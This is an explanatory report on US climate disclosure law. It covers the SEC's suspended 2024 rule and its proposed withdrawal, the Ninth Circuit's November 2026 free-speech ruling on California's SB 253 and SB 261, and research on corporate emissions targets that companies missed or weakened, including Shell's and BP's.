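The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which decides what listed companies must tell investors, adopted a climate reporting rule in March 2024 and suspended it a month later. Companies published some reports under the CSRD before the EU narrowed it, but none has ever had to comply with the SEC rule, so it provides no evidence of what compliance does. The rule's history does, however, show how a new majority of commissioners can undo a mandate that rests on an agency's reading of an old statute.

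### From guidance to a rule

The SEC began with guidance in 2010 that explained when its existing rules required companies to discuss climate change. Those rules require American companies to describe their business, legal proceedings and main risks, and their managers to discuss trends that affect results. An electricity company that expects a new law to force it to replace its coal plants would have to mention this under several headings, while a software company with little exposure to climate risk could leave the subject out. The test was financial materiality, which depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important when deciding whether to buy or sell.

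In March 2022 the SEC proposed requiring listed companies to disclose climate information, including their greenhouse gas emissions. The SBA Office of Advocacy represents small businesses within the US government. According to its *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, the office asked the SEC that year to reconsider the breadth of the proposal's Scope 3 requirements. These could have affected even unlisted small firms, because a listed carmaker, for example, would have had to ask its suppliers for emissions figures.

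The commissioners approved the final rule by three votes to two on 6 March 2024, without a requirement to report Scope 3 emissions. The rule required only larger companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only where those emissions were material. By the SEC's count for 2025, about 2,900 of the 6,766 companies covered by the rule would have faced the emissions requirement.

Most of the rest followed the TCFD's four headings:

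| TCFD heading | What the final rule asked for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The board's oversight of climate risks; management's role | Board oversight had to be described whether or not the risks were material |
| Strategy | Climate risks and their effects; transition plans, scenario analysis and internal carbon prices | Material risks only; plans, scenarios and prices only if the company used them |
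| Risk management | How the company identifies, assesses and manages climate risks | Material risks only |
| Metrics and targets | Scope 1 and 2 emissions; climate targets | Only if material; emissions from larger companies only |

The rule therefore repeated the TCFD's imbalance in favour of governance. It also required more disclosure from companies that were already doing more about climate risk. Suppose two hotel chains own similar beachfront buildings. One has tested its plans against several flood scenarios and set an emissions target, and the other has done neither. Both would have to disclose a material flood risk, but only the first might have to publish its scenarios and report progress on its target each year. This would have given the second chain a reason not to test scenarios or set a target.

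The SEC also required a note in the audited accounts on the cost of storms, floods and other severe weather, which the TCFD had not asked for. A company had to report these costs if they reached 1% of its profit or loss before tax, unless they totaled less than $100,000. A restaurant chain that earned $30 million before tax and spent $350,000 repairing hurricane damage would have passed the $300,000 threshold, although few investors would sell their shares over such a sum. A similar threshold applied to amounts on the balance sheet.

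Larger companies would also have needed limited assurance for their emissions figures from the third year after emissions reporting began. The largest would have had to move to reasonable assurance in the seventh year.

### A rule suspended before it applied

Opponents sued in several federal courts within weeks, and a judicial panel sent all the cases to the Eighth Circuit, an appeals court in the Midwest. On 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended its own rule until the court had decided. Nearly every listed company was due to start complying by its 2027 financial year, so the suspension would have caused little delay if the SEC had won quickly. But because of the suspension, no company was reporting under the rule, and no investor was using the reports, when control of the agency changed.

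On 27 March 2025 the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. That July it told the court that it did not intend to reconsider the rule for the time being and asked the judges to decide the case. A ruling against the rule would have spared the SEC the work of repealing it, which requires a published proposal, a period for public comment and a reasoned explanation. On 12 September 2025 the court instead paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through that procedure or resumed defending it, and said that the choice was the agency's responsibility. The court has never ruled on whether the rule was lawful.

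On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to withdraw the whole rule. It had received more than 19,000 comments when the comment period closed on 3 August, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). Most were copies of three form letters, though several hundred people and organisations wrote their own. The total is weak evidence of the balance of opinion among investors.

On 31 August the SEC, which had not yet adopted a final withdrawal, told the court that it was still reviewing the comments. Until it adopts one, the 2024 rule remains suspended and the 2010 guidance applies. Withdrawal is unlikely to end the dispute, because several Democratic-led states have asked the courts to keep the rule. According to the Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules*, senior SEC officials told reporters they would be "quite surprised" if nobody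 sued.

### Two readings of the securities laws

The SEC's power to require disclosure comes mainly from two laws that Congress passed after the 1929 crash. The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items that a company must disclose when it sells shares to the public, such as its business, its debts and its directors' pay. It also lets the SEC require "such other information" as is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 has a shorter list for companies whose shares trade on an exchange and sets a similar standard for their regular reports.

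In 2024 the SEC interpreted these words as allowing it to add to the lists. Climate risks can affect a company's finances, investors wanted better information about them, and the SEC had required some environmental disclosures for fifty years.

In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), its proposal to withdraw the rule, the SEC calls the rule "a dramatic overreach". It argues that anything it adds to the required disclosures must resemble what Congress listed, namely information about the company's business and finances. Otherwise, it argues, the SEC could demand disclosure on any subject that interested some group of investors. In support, it cites the 1934 Act, which requires the SEC to substitute information "of comparable character" when a listed item doesn't fit a class of companies.

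The document also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a rule of vast economic and political significance. Congress had considered climate disclosure bills in 2018 and 2021 and passed none of them. It had assigned the collection of emissions data to the EPA, which has the scientific staff that the SEC lacks. The point about the EPA is weaker because the agency proposed in 2025 to stop collecting most of the data, as the SEC's document acknowledges.

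The SEC's commissioners in 2024 and 2026 both cited the 1970s as precedent. A 1969 law required federal agencies to consider the environment, and the SEC responded with narrow rules, such as one requiring companies to disclose the material cost of complying with pollution laws. The 2024 commissioners saw these rules as the start of a long practice of requiring environmental disclosure. The 2026 commissioners point out that the SEC said in 1975 that it generally could not require disclosure only to promote social goals, and that it had never adopted a broad climate rule before 2024.

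The 1975 statement shows a difficulty in using disclosure to change conduct. The SEC accepted then that disclosure might indirectly affect what companies do, but said it could not require disclosure solely for that purpose. In 2026 it treats the likely effect on conduct as a reason to oppose the climate rule. It argues that detailed questions about boards, plans and targets would push companies to manage climate risk in a particular way, and that state law leaves the running of companies to their managers. The announcement of the proposal, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (Newsfile, 2026), says disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". Changes in conduct, which economists look for as a sign that disclosure works, would have been evidence against the SEC in court.

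The narrower reading is more convincing against some parts of the rule than others. An oil company's material climate risks are clearly part of its business and finances. A description of how its board oversees an immaterial risk is much less like anything on Congress's lists, and the 1% threshold for storm damage is hard to defend as a measure of what investors need. In 2024 the SEC said it intended the parts of the rule to stand independently, which might have let a court strike out some and keep the rest. It now says the parts make no sense separately and should all be removed.

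The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program warns that if courts accept the argument, it would threaten any disclosure duty, on climate or otherwise, that is not closely tied to the statutory lists or to financial information. It would also make it harder for the SEC to respond to new kinds of risk. The commissioners of 2026 reply that they could still adapt the rules to new financial products, as long as the information resembles what Congress asked for.

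### What investors needed and what it cost

Supporters of the rule wanted climate information that was consistent, comparable and reliable. Companies would have published it in one place, under shared definitions, in documents that carry legal liability. Investors would no longer have needed to search through sustainability reports in which each company chose what to reveal.

The SEC now replies that existing rules already require companies to disclose whatever is material, and that more detail would make this information harder to find. It argues that investors with a special interest in the climate can pay for their own research instead of passing the cost to every shareholder. It also doubts that the reports would have been comparable. The rule let each company choose how to count its emissions, as long as it described the method, whereas the EPA prescribes how plants must count theirs.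 This criticism is fair, but it could equally support a stricter rule.

To see what companies disclose without the rule, the SEC's staff searched almost 88,000 annual reports from 2016 to 2025 for terms such as "climate change" and "greenhouse gas". About 47% of those filed in 2024 and 2025 contained at least one. The share was around 80% among the largest companies and 33% among the smallest. But a report counts even if it has only one sentence saying that climate change might affect the business, and the staff warn that the search does not measure the depth or quality of disclosures.

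Emissions figures better show whether investors already had the information the rule would have given them. The staff matched 5,391 companies to a commercial database and found that 23% of them, and 55% of the largest, had published Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions anywhere for 2023. The database may have missed some figures, and not every company's emissions are material, but many large companies apparently gave investors no emissions total.

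On cost, the SEC estimated in 2024 that a company would spend between less than $197,000 and more than $739,000 a year, averaged over the first ten years. In 2026 it updated its figures for inflation, added them up and estimated that withdrawal would save companies about $4.9 billion a year over a decade. Dividing by the 6,766 companies gives:

$4.9 billion ÷ 6,766 ≈ $724,000 per company per year.

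The total therefore implies an average close to the top of the 2024 range. The calculation assumes that every company bears the full cost of every requirement for its filing status. The SEC acknowledges that a company would pay less if it had no climate target, ran no scenario analysis or already published similar information. Some companies might pay more, and the estimate leaves out costs that the SEC could not quantify, but $4.9 billion still looks like a high estimate.

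The most expensive requirement was the note in the accounts on severe weather and other climate effects, which would have cost about $527,000 to set up and $395,000 a year afterwards. Reporting Scope 1 and 2 emissions would have cost $151,000 in the first year and $67,000 a year after that, on the 2024 estimates. Assurance would have added to this, as would deciding whether the emissions were material, a cost the SEC did not estimate separately. Even so, a rule limited to measured emissions, the kind of disclosure with the best evidence of real effects in Britain and the United States, would have been much cheaper.

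The SEC did not put a monetary value on the information that investors would lose, because it considered doing so impracticable. Officials in New Zealand and the EU also had trouble putting a monetary value on benefits. The commissioners are therefore comparing $4.9 billion with a verbal description of the loss, and the result depends on how much weight they give that description.

### Evidence from a rule that nobody followed

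Companies may have started to prepare before the SEC suspended the rule. The SEC published its proposal two years before the final vote, and the share of annual reports that mention the climate rose most clearly from 2021. Matteo Tonello's *Corporate Climate Disclosures and Practices* (2025), which the SEC cites, found that 41% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had a published climate target in 2024, up from 22% in 2021.

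These increases could reflect preparation for the rule, but many of the same companies also faced pressure from investors, European law and California's new climate laws. The 2021 rise also began before the SEC proposed the rule. A researcher could compare large companies with the small ones that were exempt from emissions reporting, but the large ones were also more likely to face the other pressures. The SEC's staff do not claim to know what caused the trend, and a published target does not show that a company has cut its emissions.

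The cost estimate assumes that companies had spent nothing on setting up their reporting, because the suspension came within a month of the final vote. That may be wrong for companies that began work after the 2022 proposal, and the SEC has asked them for evidence. Withdrawing the rule would not save any money they had already spent.

Share prices are another possible source of evidence, because investors react to what they expect a rule to do. They are hard to interpret here. Suppose investors think the rule would cost a company $10 million in total but save it $4 million by making lenders less wary. They also give the rule an even chance of surviving in court. When the SEC adopts it, the company's value should change by:

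0.5 × (4 − 10) = −$3 million.

The $3 million fall alone is not enough to work out the rule's cost, its benefit or the odds of it taking effect. The odds mattered here because The Wall Street Journal had reported in February 2024 that the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was preparing for lawsuits. In Britain, Jouvenot and Krueger could observe how prices moved when companies published their first emissions figures, but the American rule never reached the stage where companies had to publish.

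Withdrawal would leave the law against fraud in place. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that companies would still have to assess climate matters under existing disclosure rules and antifraud principles. A company can still face a lawsuit or SEC action if it tells investors its warehouses are safe from flooding when its own engineers have reported otherwise, provided the difference is material. It must also disclose any material facts needed to keep its other statements from misleading investors.

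Antifraud law does not require companies to measure their emissions. A company that has never measured them, and says nothing about them, has usually made no false statement. The 2024 rule would have required larger companies to find out whether their emissions were material, and to put any material figures in a filing that exposed them to liability. The SEC once saw that liability as a way to make the figures more reliable, but it now lists the reduced risk of litigation among the benefits of withdrawing the rule.

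### The weakness of an old statute

No act of Congress specifically required the 2024 rule. Three commissioners adopted it under statutes from the 1930s, and a later majority could stop defending it and then interpret the same statutes differently. This was easier because the rule was suspended before it took effect. The SEC says that nobody can reasonably have relied on it, which removes a common objection to an agency reversing itself.

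A mandate set out explicitly in legislation can still be cut, as the CSRD was, but the legislation changes who has to agree to the cuts. The EU had to get a new directive approved by its Parliament and its member states, and the largest companies still have to report. The SEC can cut its own rule with a majority vote of its commissioners and reasons that a court will accept. By September 2026 it had three commissioners, all Republicans, and two vacant seats that Democrats had held.

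The SEC's grounds for withdrawal also affect how easily a later majority of commissioners could adopt a new rule. Had the SEC relied only on cost, a later majority could weigh the costs differently and propose one, but if a court agrees that the SEC lacks the authority, that majority would probably have to wait for Congress to act.

The SEC made a similar argument in September 2026, when it proposed to stop overseeing shareholder votes on subjects such as climate change and executive pay, as The Straits Times' *US SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers* reported. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that it had no statutory authority over such votes and that the states should regulate them. Investors could use these votes to ask for climate information when no rule required it, and that may now be harder too.

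## California's climate laws and the free-speech ruling of November 2026

California's legislature passed the state's two climate disclosure laws in 2023, so they don't face the objection the SEC now raises against its own rule, that an agency stretched an old statute. Business groups instead challenged them under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which binds legislatures as well as agencies. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and American courts extend that protection to companies. On 9 November 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, let the state go on collecting Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures but held that its demands for Scope 3 figures and climate-risk reports were probably unconstitutional.

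### One law for figures and one for narrative

SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions every year. They were to start with Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2026 and add Scope 3 in 2027. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

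The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, runs both schemes. The law firm O'Melveny explains that CARB's draft checklist let companies base their SB 261 risk reports on the TCFD recommendations or the ISSB standards. CARB said the reports should cover the TCFD's four headings and could describe gaps in the company's assessment, according to WilmerHale's *California's Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025). SB 261 therefore requires mainly narrative, unlike SB 253, which requires metrics.

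Both laws cover private companies as well as listed ones, and both count revenue earned anywhere. A family-owned grocery chain with $2 billion in sales, most of them in Texas, would have to report its emissions if it also did business in California. Gibson Dunn, the challengers' law firm, complained that SB 261 covered companies that had never sold a product in the state or spoken publicly about the climate.

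The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $500,000 a year under SB 253 and $50,000 under SB 261. The maximum fine under SB 253 is still well above what the SEC expected a first year of Scope 1 and 2 reporting to cost, so a company that had to pay it would not save money by ignoring the law. Under SB 261, a careful risk report could easily cost more than $50,000, so for some companies the fine might have been cheaper.

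### The first deadline

CARB first set the deadline for emissions reports at 30 June 2026 and then moved it to 10 August, as Dechert's *Enforcement Of California Climate Disclosure Law Paused* (2025) recounts. It later moved the deadline to 10 November, and the ruling, which came out the day before, left that date in place. CARB made some allowances for the first year. It will publish the data, which should show how many of the 1,971 companies filed. A week after the deadline, California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026) reported that lawmakers and investors would soon see the figures.

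Economists will find the Californian figures harder to use than the British ones. Many of these companies had never published their emissions, so there may be no earlier record to compare with the first reports. Economists could use the EPA's data as that record for companies with large industrial plants, but not for banks or chains of shops.

The risk reports were due first, on 1 January 2026. The challengers had lost in the district court in August 2025 and had asked the Supreme Court for an emergency order. On 18 November, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. Its two-sentence order, *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025), gave no reasons. The challengers' lawyer, Eugene Scalia (2025), withdrew the Supreme Court application the same day. CARB then announced that it would not enforce the January deadline and opened a public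 docket where companies could file risk reports voluntarily, according to Greenberg Glusker's *Reporting In Limbo* (2025).

### Three tests for compelled speech

American courts decide whether a state may compel speech by first asking what kind of speech it is. A law that singles out speech by its content normally faces strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Eleven days before the climate ruling, Judge Tallman (2026), writing for the same court in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, applied this test to a California law that stopped employers from punishing staff who skipped meetings about politics or religion, and ruled against the state.

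Commercial speech gets less protection. In *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on advertising by electricity companies, the Supreme Court set out a test known as intermediate scrutiny. The state needs only a substantial interest. The law must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. A state can require a "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosure of this kind if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and is not too burdensome. The Supreme Court did not define the quoted words in that case, and appeals courts have since disagreed about what they mean.

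The classification therefore largely decides the outcome, and climate reports are hard to classify. An emissions total is neither an advertisement nor an offer to sell something. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the judges at the January 2026 hearing repeatedly raised how closely the disclosures were "tethered" to commercial transactions. Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* reports the challengers' reply that the disclosures were tethered to no transaction, because they covered everything a company sold and appeared outside any advertisement or offer.

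Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026) sets out how the judges sorted the disclosures:

| | Scope 1 and 2 figures | Scope 3 figures | Climate-risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| District court, August 2025 | Commercial; passes *Zauderer* | Commercial; passes *Zauderer* | Commercial; passes intermediate scrutiny |
| Ninth Circuit majority, November 2026 | Commercial; likely passes intermediate scrutiny | Noncommercial; likely fails strict scrutiny | Noncommercial; likely fails strict scrutiny |
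| Judge Bennett, partly dissenting | Would block | Would block | Would block |

### Why the Scope 1 and 2 figures survived

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, held that speech can be commercial even if it does not propose a transaction. Scope 1 and 2 figures are standardised facts about a company's own operations, and they bear directly on decisions to invest in the company, lend to it or insure it. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparing the figures to product warnings because "higher emissions may signal a greater risk of diminished returns".

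The majority had reason to group Scope 2 with Scope 1, because a company chooses to use electricity and can read the amount off its bill. The challengers had argued that Scope 2 is inherently controversial because it makes a company report somebody else's emissions, and it is true that the power station physically produces them.

It also mattered that companies report their emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide and don't have to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy, even if readers disapprove of the figures. The conflict minerals rule in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the best-known American case on compelled corporate reports, went further. It required some companies using minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington struck down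 that statement in 2014 and again in 2015 because it made a company confess to moral responsibility for a war. The companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports.

After classifying the figures as commercial, the majority asked whether they served a substantial interest. It accepted two of the interests California offered, giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions, but rejected the third, preventing misleading claims. California had argued that some companies deceived consumers by advertising themselves as green. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found no proof that companies that talked about the climate routinely misled anyone, and it did not consider it inherently misleading to lobby against climate laws while using green branding. A state that wants to justify a disclosure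 law as a way to prevent greenwashing will need a record of specific false or misleading statements. The studies of cheap talk supply little of that, because they mostly found vague statements.

The majority also wanted evidence that reporting reduces emissions, and credited studies that found cuts of about 7% to 8% where companies had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Those figures match the main estimates for British companies and American plants, though there is less evidence for Scope 2. Still, the court had more evidence than the D.C. Circuit had in the 2015 conflict-minerals case, when it complained that the government was only speculating about whether its rule would reduce the fighting.

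Evidence that disclosure changes companies' conduct would have hurt the SEC in court but helped California, because a state may regulate pollution and can say openly that a disclosure law is meant to reduce it. The challengers saw that this argument was useful to the state, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) claims that California had earlier denied having that aim.

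A disclosure requirement can fail intermediate scrutiny, as an earlier Ninth Circuit case shows. California had wanted products containing the weedkiller glyphosate to carry a cancer warning, though scientists disagreed about the danger. In *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, the court held that the warning failed this test, partly because the state had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making the manufacturers do it.

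### Why Scope 3 fell

Scope 3 figures describe what a company's suppliers and customers do. The majority held that these figures were too loosely connected to the company's own operations, and to investors' decisions about it, to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. The challengers had argued that the state could estimate companies' emissions itself. That argument failed against the Scope 1 and 2 requirements, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means, but it helped defeat the Scope 3 requirement.

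The court's main practical concern was accuracy. A company must either collect data from thousands of suppliers and customers or use industry averages, and the judges thought neither method reliable enough to justify compelling the speech. Their concern was reasonable, since investors can't learn anything about a company's own suppliers from an industry average.

The claim that Scope 3 emissions are too remote to interest investors is less convincing. Most of a carmaker's Scope 3 emissions come from petrol that drivers burn in its cars. If governments restrict petrol cars, the company loses sales, so investors have a reason to ask about those emissions. Investors in oil companies have the same reason. A narrower law that covered only emissions from companies' products in such industries might have been easier to defend.

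National Law Review (2026) notes that the court found no evidence in the record that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The studies behind the 7% to 8% estimates could not have found such an effect, because the British and American laws they examined did not require Scope 3 figures. The evidence is missing because few governments have required this reporting, and a state can hardly show that a new kind of disclosure works before anyone has had to make it. California may now have to wait for results from Europe or Australia, where some companies must report Scope 3.

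Without Scope 3 reporting, companies can more easily make their remaining figures look better. Suppose a supermarket chain emits 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which 100,000 come from its own lorries. It sells the lorries to a haulage firm and hires them back with their drivers. Its Scope 1 emissions fall to 200,000 tonnes, although every lorry makes the same journeys. Under the original law, the chain would have had to report the other 100,000 tonnes under Scope 3. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, told California Political Review that it was "absurd" for a company to be able to contract out its emissions and disclaim responsibility for them. Carbon accounting firms put Scope 3 at 70% to 90% of the average company's footprint, though these firms sell Scope 3 measurement.

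### Why the risk report fell

SB 261 defines climate-related financial risk as a material risk of harm to a company's financial results from physical or transition risks. The majority disagreed with the district court, which had treated this as ordinary business information. The majority reasoned that to write the report, a company would have to predict uncertain events, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and then say how climate change ought to affect its strategy. Judge Nguyen called these "subjective ideological assessments".

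A wine producer, for example, could report as fact that it lost 200 acres of vines to fire last year. In a risk report, it would also have to assess how likely the state is to ration water, whether customers will turn against wine shipped in heavy bottles, and whether it should therefore move its vineyards north. Those assessments would depend partly on what it thinks of climate policy. The district court had also described the assessments as subjective and predictive, so the two courts mostly disagreed about whether that made them noncommercial.

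The majority objected to predictions combined with judgments about what a company should do, on a politically contested subject, inside a framework that the state prescribed. Prediction alone cannot be the problem, because the SEC's older rules already make listed companies discuss trends, and that can also involve guesswork, as when a company foresees a cocoa shortage. It is unclear how much of this combination a law must contain to violate the First Amendment. For example, the ruling doesn't settle whether a law could require companies to publish only their expected flood losses, which would be predictive but contain few opinions.

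The closest precedent in the same court is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report to its attorney general whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with them. The state described this as a transparency measure and did not tell the companies which definitions to adopt. But the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny, because companies had to reveal their opinions on controversial questions to comply. SB 261 also let companies reach their own conclusions, and the court still ruled against it.

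Applying strict scrutiny, the majority found less restrictive ways for California to pursue both of its aims. The state could inform investors by publicising what companies already disclose or by encouraging voluntary reports. The TCFD's record suggests that encouragement would work badly, since few companies volunteered their scenario analysis. California could also cut emissions by regulating them directly. An emissions limit would cost most companies far more than a report, but free-speech law can treat it as less restrictive because it doesn't make them say anything.

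The state also lacked sufficient evidence that SB 261 would reduce emissions. This gap is harder to excuse than the one for Scope 3, because Britain and New Zealand had required similar narrative reports for several years, and neither had produced good evidence that companies emitted less as a result.

### Judge Bennett's objection

Judge Mark Bennett, dissenting in part, agreed that SB 261 and SB 253's Scope 3 requirement should be blocked, but would have blocked the rest of SB 253 too. He reasoned that a company's emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

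He worries that a state that could demand anything of interest to investors could demand almost anything, since some investors would like to know how a company's directors vote or which campaigns it supports. The SEC's commissioners made much the same argument in 2026 about their own powers. The majority answers that the information must be factual and concern the company's own operations, as well as being useful to investors. Those requirements exclude opinions about campaigns, but perhaps not a list of the company's donations, which is factual, concerns its conduct and has some bearing on its prospects. The majority's limits are workable for emissions, but later cases will have to show whether they work for other subjects.

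### What remains undecided

The court ruled only on a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while a lawsuit continues. It decided which side was likely to win, and both sides can still present evidence in the district court. California could look for evidence on Scope 3, and the challengers could dispute the studies behind the 7% to 8% figure.

The district court must first decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without the Scope 3 duties. If it can't, the court would probably strike down the Scope 1 and 2 duties too, after companies have filed their first reports. SB 253 says that its other provisions should survive if a court strikes one down, which improves the state's chances of keeping the Scope 1 and 2 duties.

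Either side had until 23 November 2026 to ask for a rehearing, unless the court extended the deadline, and could also petition the Supreme Court. No petition appears to have been reported by 1 December. Bills to require emissions reports had already stalled in Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey, New York and Washington, and their sponsors now have a reason to leave out Scope 3. The majority's distinction between facts and judgments could also apply to AI statutes. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the same court is hearing xAI's challenge to a California law on disclosing training data.

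## Company climate targets that were missed, weakened or dropped

Besides the figures on past emissions that California can still collect, many companies publish climate targets for future years. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), a report for the business research group The Conference Board, found that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025. Disclosure laws may require a company to publish its target, but none of the laws described so far requires the company to meet it.

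### The targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu studied 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020, and *Nature Climate Change* published their results in January 2025. They took the targets from companies' answers to the CDP's emissions survey. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier draft, give these outcomes:

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
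|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Reported no outcome | 320 | 30.7% |

The researchers say the 320 companies' targets "disappeared", because the companies stopped reporting progress or moved the goal to a later date. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. In 2017 the airline said it would cut its carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its activity) by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. Finnair left this target out of its financial statements for 2020 and included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, which means removing as much carbon from the atmosphere as it still emits.

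Jiang, Kim and Lu could estimate the outcome for 117 of the missing targets, which were for total emissions rather than intensity. They found that 63% of these companies would have missed. If the same share of all 320 had missed, the number of failures would rise from 88 to about 290:

88 + (0.63 × 320) ≈ 290, or 28% of the sample.

This is only a rough figure, because the companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

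The success rate is also hard to interpret. The pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft in 2020, so some companies probably met a target for total emissions because they produced less. Others may have set targets that they would have met anyway. Companies may also have reported some of the missing outcomes outside the CDP's survey. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, compared the survey with the public reports of US-listed companies and found that it left out many targets, especially in recent years. Outsiders cannot check what happened at the 320 companies because the researchers' agreement with the CDP prevents them from naming any.

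### Admitting failure cost more than silence

Few people noticed when companies missed their targets. Lu and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed theirs. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged in the report that they had fallen short, and only 16 used explicit words such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 issued a press release about it. The press covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports. The researchers found no press coverage of the targets that disappeared.

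Lu (2025) also found no significant change in share prices, the tone of press coverage or the environmental scores that ESG rating agencies give companies after companies failed to meet their targets. The study covered only 88 such failures, so it could have missed a small fall in share prices, but it would probably have detected a large one. By contrast, when companies announced new targets, the press covered them widely and rating agencies treated them as good news.

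Admitting a missed target may even have made things worse for companies. According to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, the three companies that drew bad press were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. For FedEx and Kraft Heinz, the missed target was in the headline. Their shares then fell relative to the market, and shareholders later submitted environmental proposals to both. The share price falls are weak evidence, since there are only two and many things affect share prices. But a sustainability manager who knew of these cases, and of the 320 companies that said nothing, would have good reason to let a target lapse quietly.

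Investors and regulators also learn less when companies drop targets without explanation. A lorry company might have missed its target because its electric lorries arrived late, or because it never ordered any. Only the first would give a government reason to look at the supply of electric lorries, but the government can't tell which is true if the company doesn't explain.

### Shell and BP

Other companies change their targets openly, years before the deadline. Salvador (2026), in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, reports that 83% of the companies in a Harvard database that had an emissions target revised it before its deadline. A revision can make a target stricter or weaker, so this figure does not show how many companies scaled back their targets. Aldy and colleagues built the database from the public reports of nearly 3,000 US-listed companies between 2000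 and 2024. In September 2026 they launched a public tool for tracking these changes, described in Salata Institute's *Harvard launches tool tracking corporate climate targets in U.S. public markets* (2026).

In March 2024, Shell weakened its 2030 climate target and dropped its 2035 target (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*). It had planned to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2016. It changed the 2030 target to 15% to 20% and kept its goal of net zero by 2050. Shell said the pace of the energy transition was too uncertain for a 2035 target. It said it changed the 2030 target because it expected to sell less electricity as it concentrated on its more profitable power business.

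Electricity sales matter because an intensity target limits the average emissions per unit of energy sold. Suppose an energy company sells 90 units of petrol, each causing 80 grams of carbon dioxide, and 10 units of wind power that cause none. Its average is 72 grams per unit. If it sells 30 units of wind power instead of 10, the average falls to 60, although drivers burn as much petrol as before. Shell could have met much of its target by selling more electricity, and its decision to sell less made the target harder to reach. At the same time, it announced an ambition to cut the total emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15% to 20% between 2021 and 2030, which a company cannot achieve by adding wind power.

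BP had promised to produce less oil and gas, a stricter commitment than an intensity target. In 2019 it produced about 2.6 million barrels a day, counting gas as the equivalent amount of oil. It revised its plan for 2030 twice:

| Date of plan | Planned output in 2030, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 million (40% below 2019) |
| February 2023 | About 2 million (25% below 2019) |
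| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million |

In 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, BP's chief executive Bernard Looney said that governments and customers wanted secure and affordable energy as well as cleaner energy. His successor, Murray Auchincloss, said in 2025 that BP had gone "too far, too fast". BP also cut its planned annual spending on the energy transition by more than 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe Chastised Trump’s Climate Rollback. Now It’s Delaying Its Own Green Goals*.

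BP's shares had performed worse than its rivals', and the activist fund Elliott had bought a stake before the second revision. Climate disclosure rules rely heavily on investors to press companies to change, but these investors could read BP's plans and wanted it to produce more oil. The published target still let everyone see how far BP had retreated, which a vague promise to "support the energy transition" would not have done.

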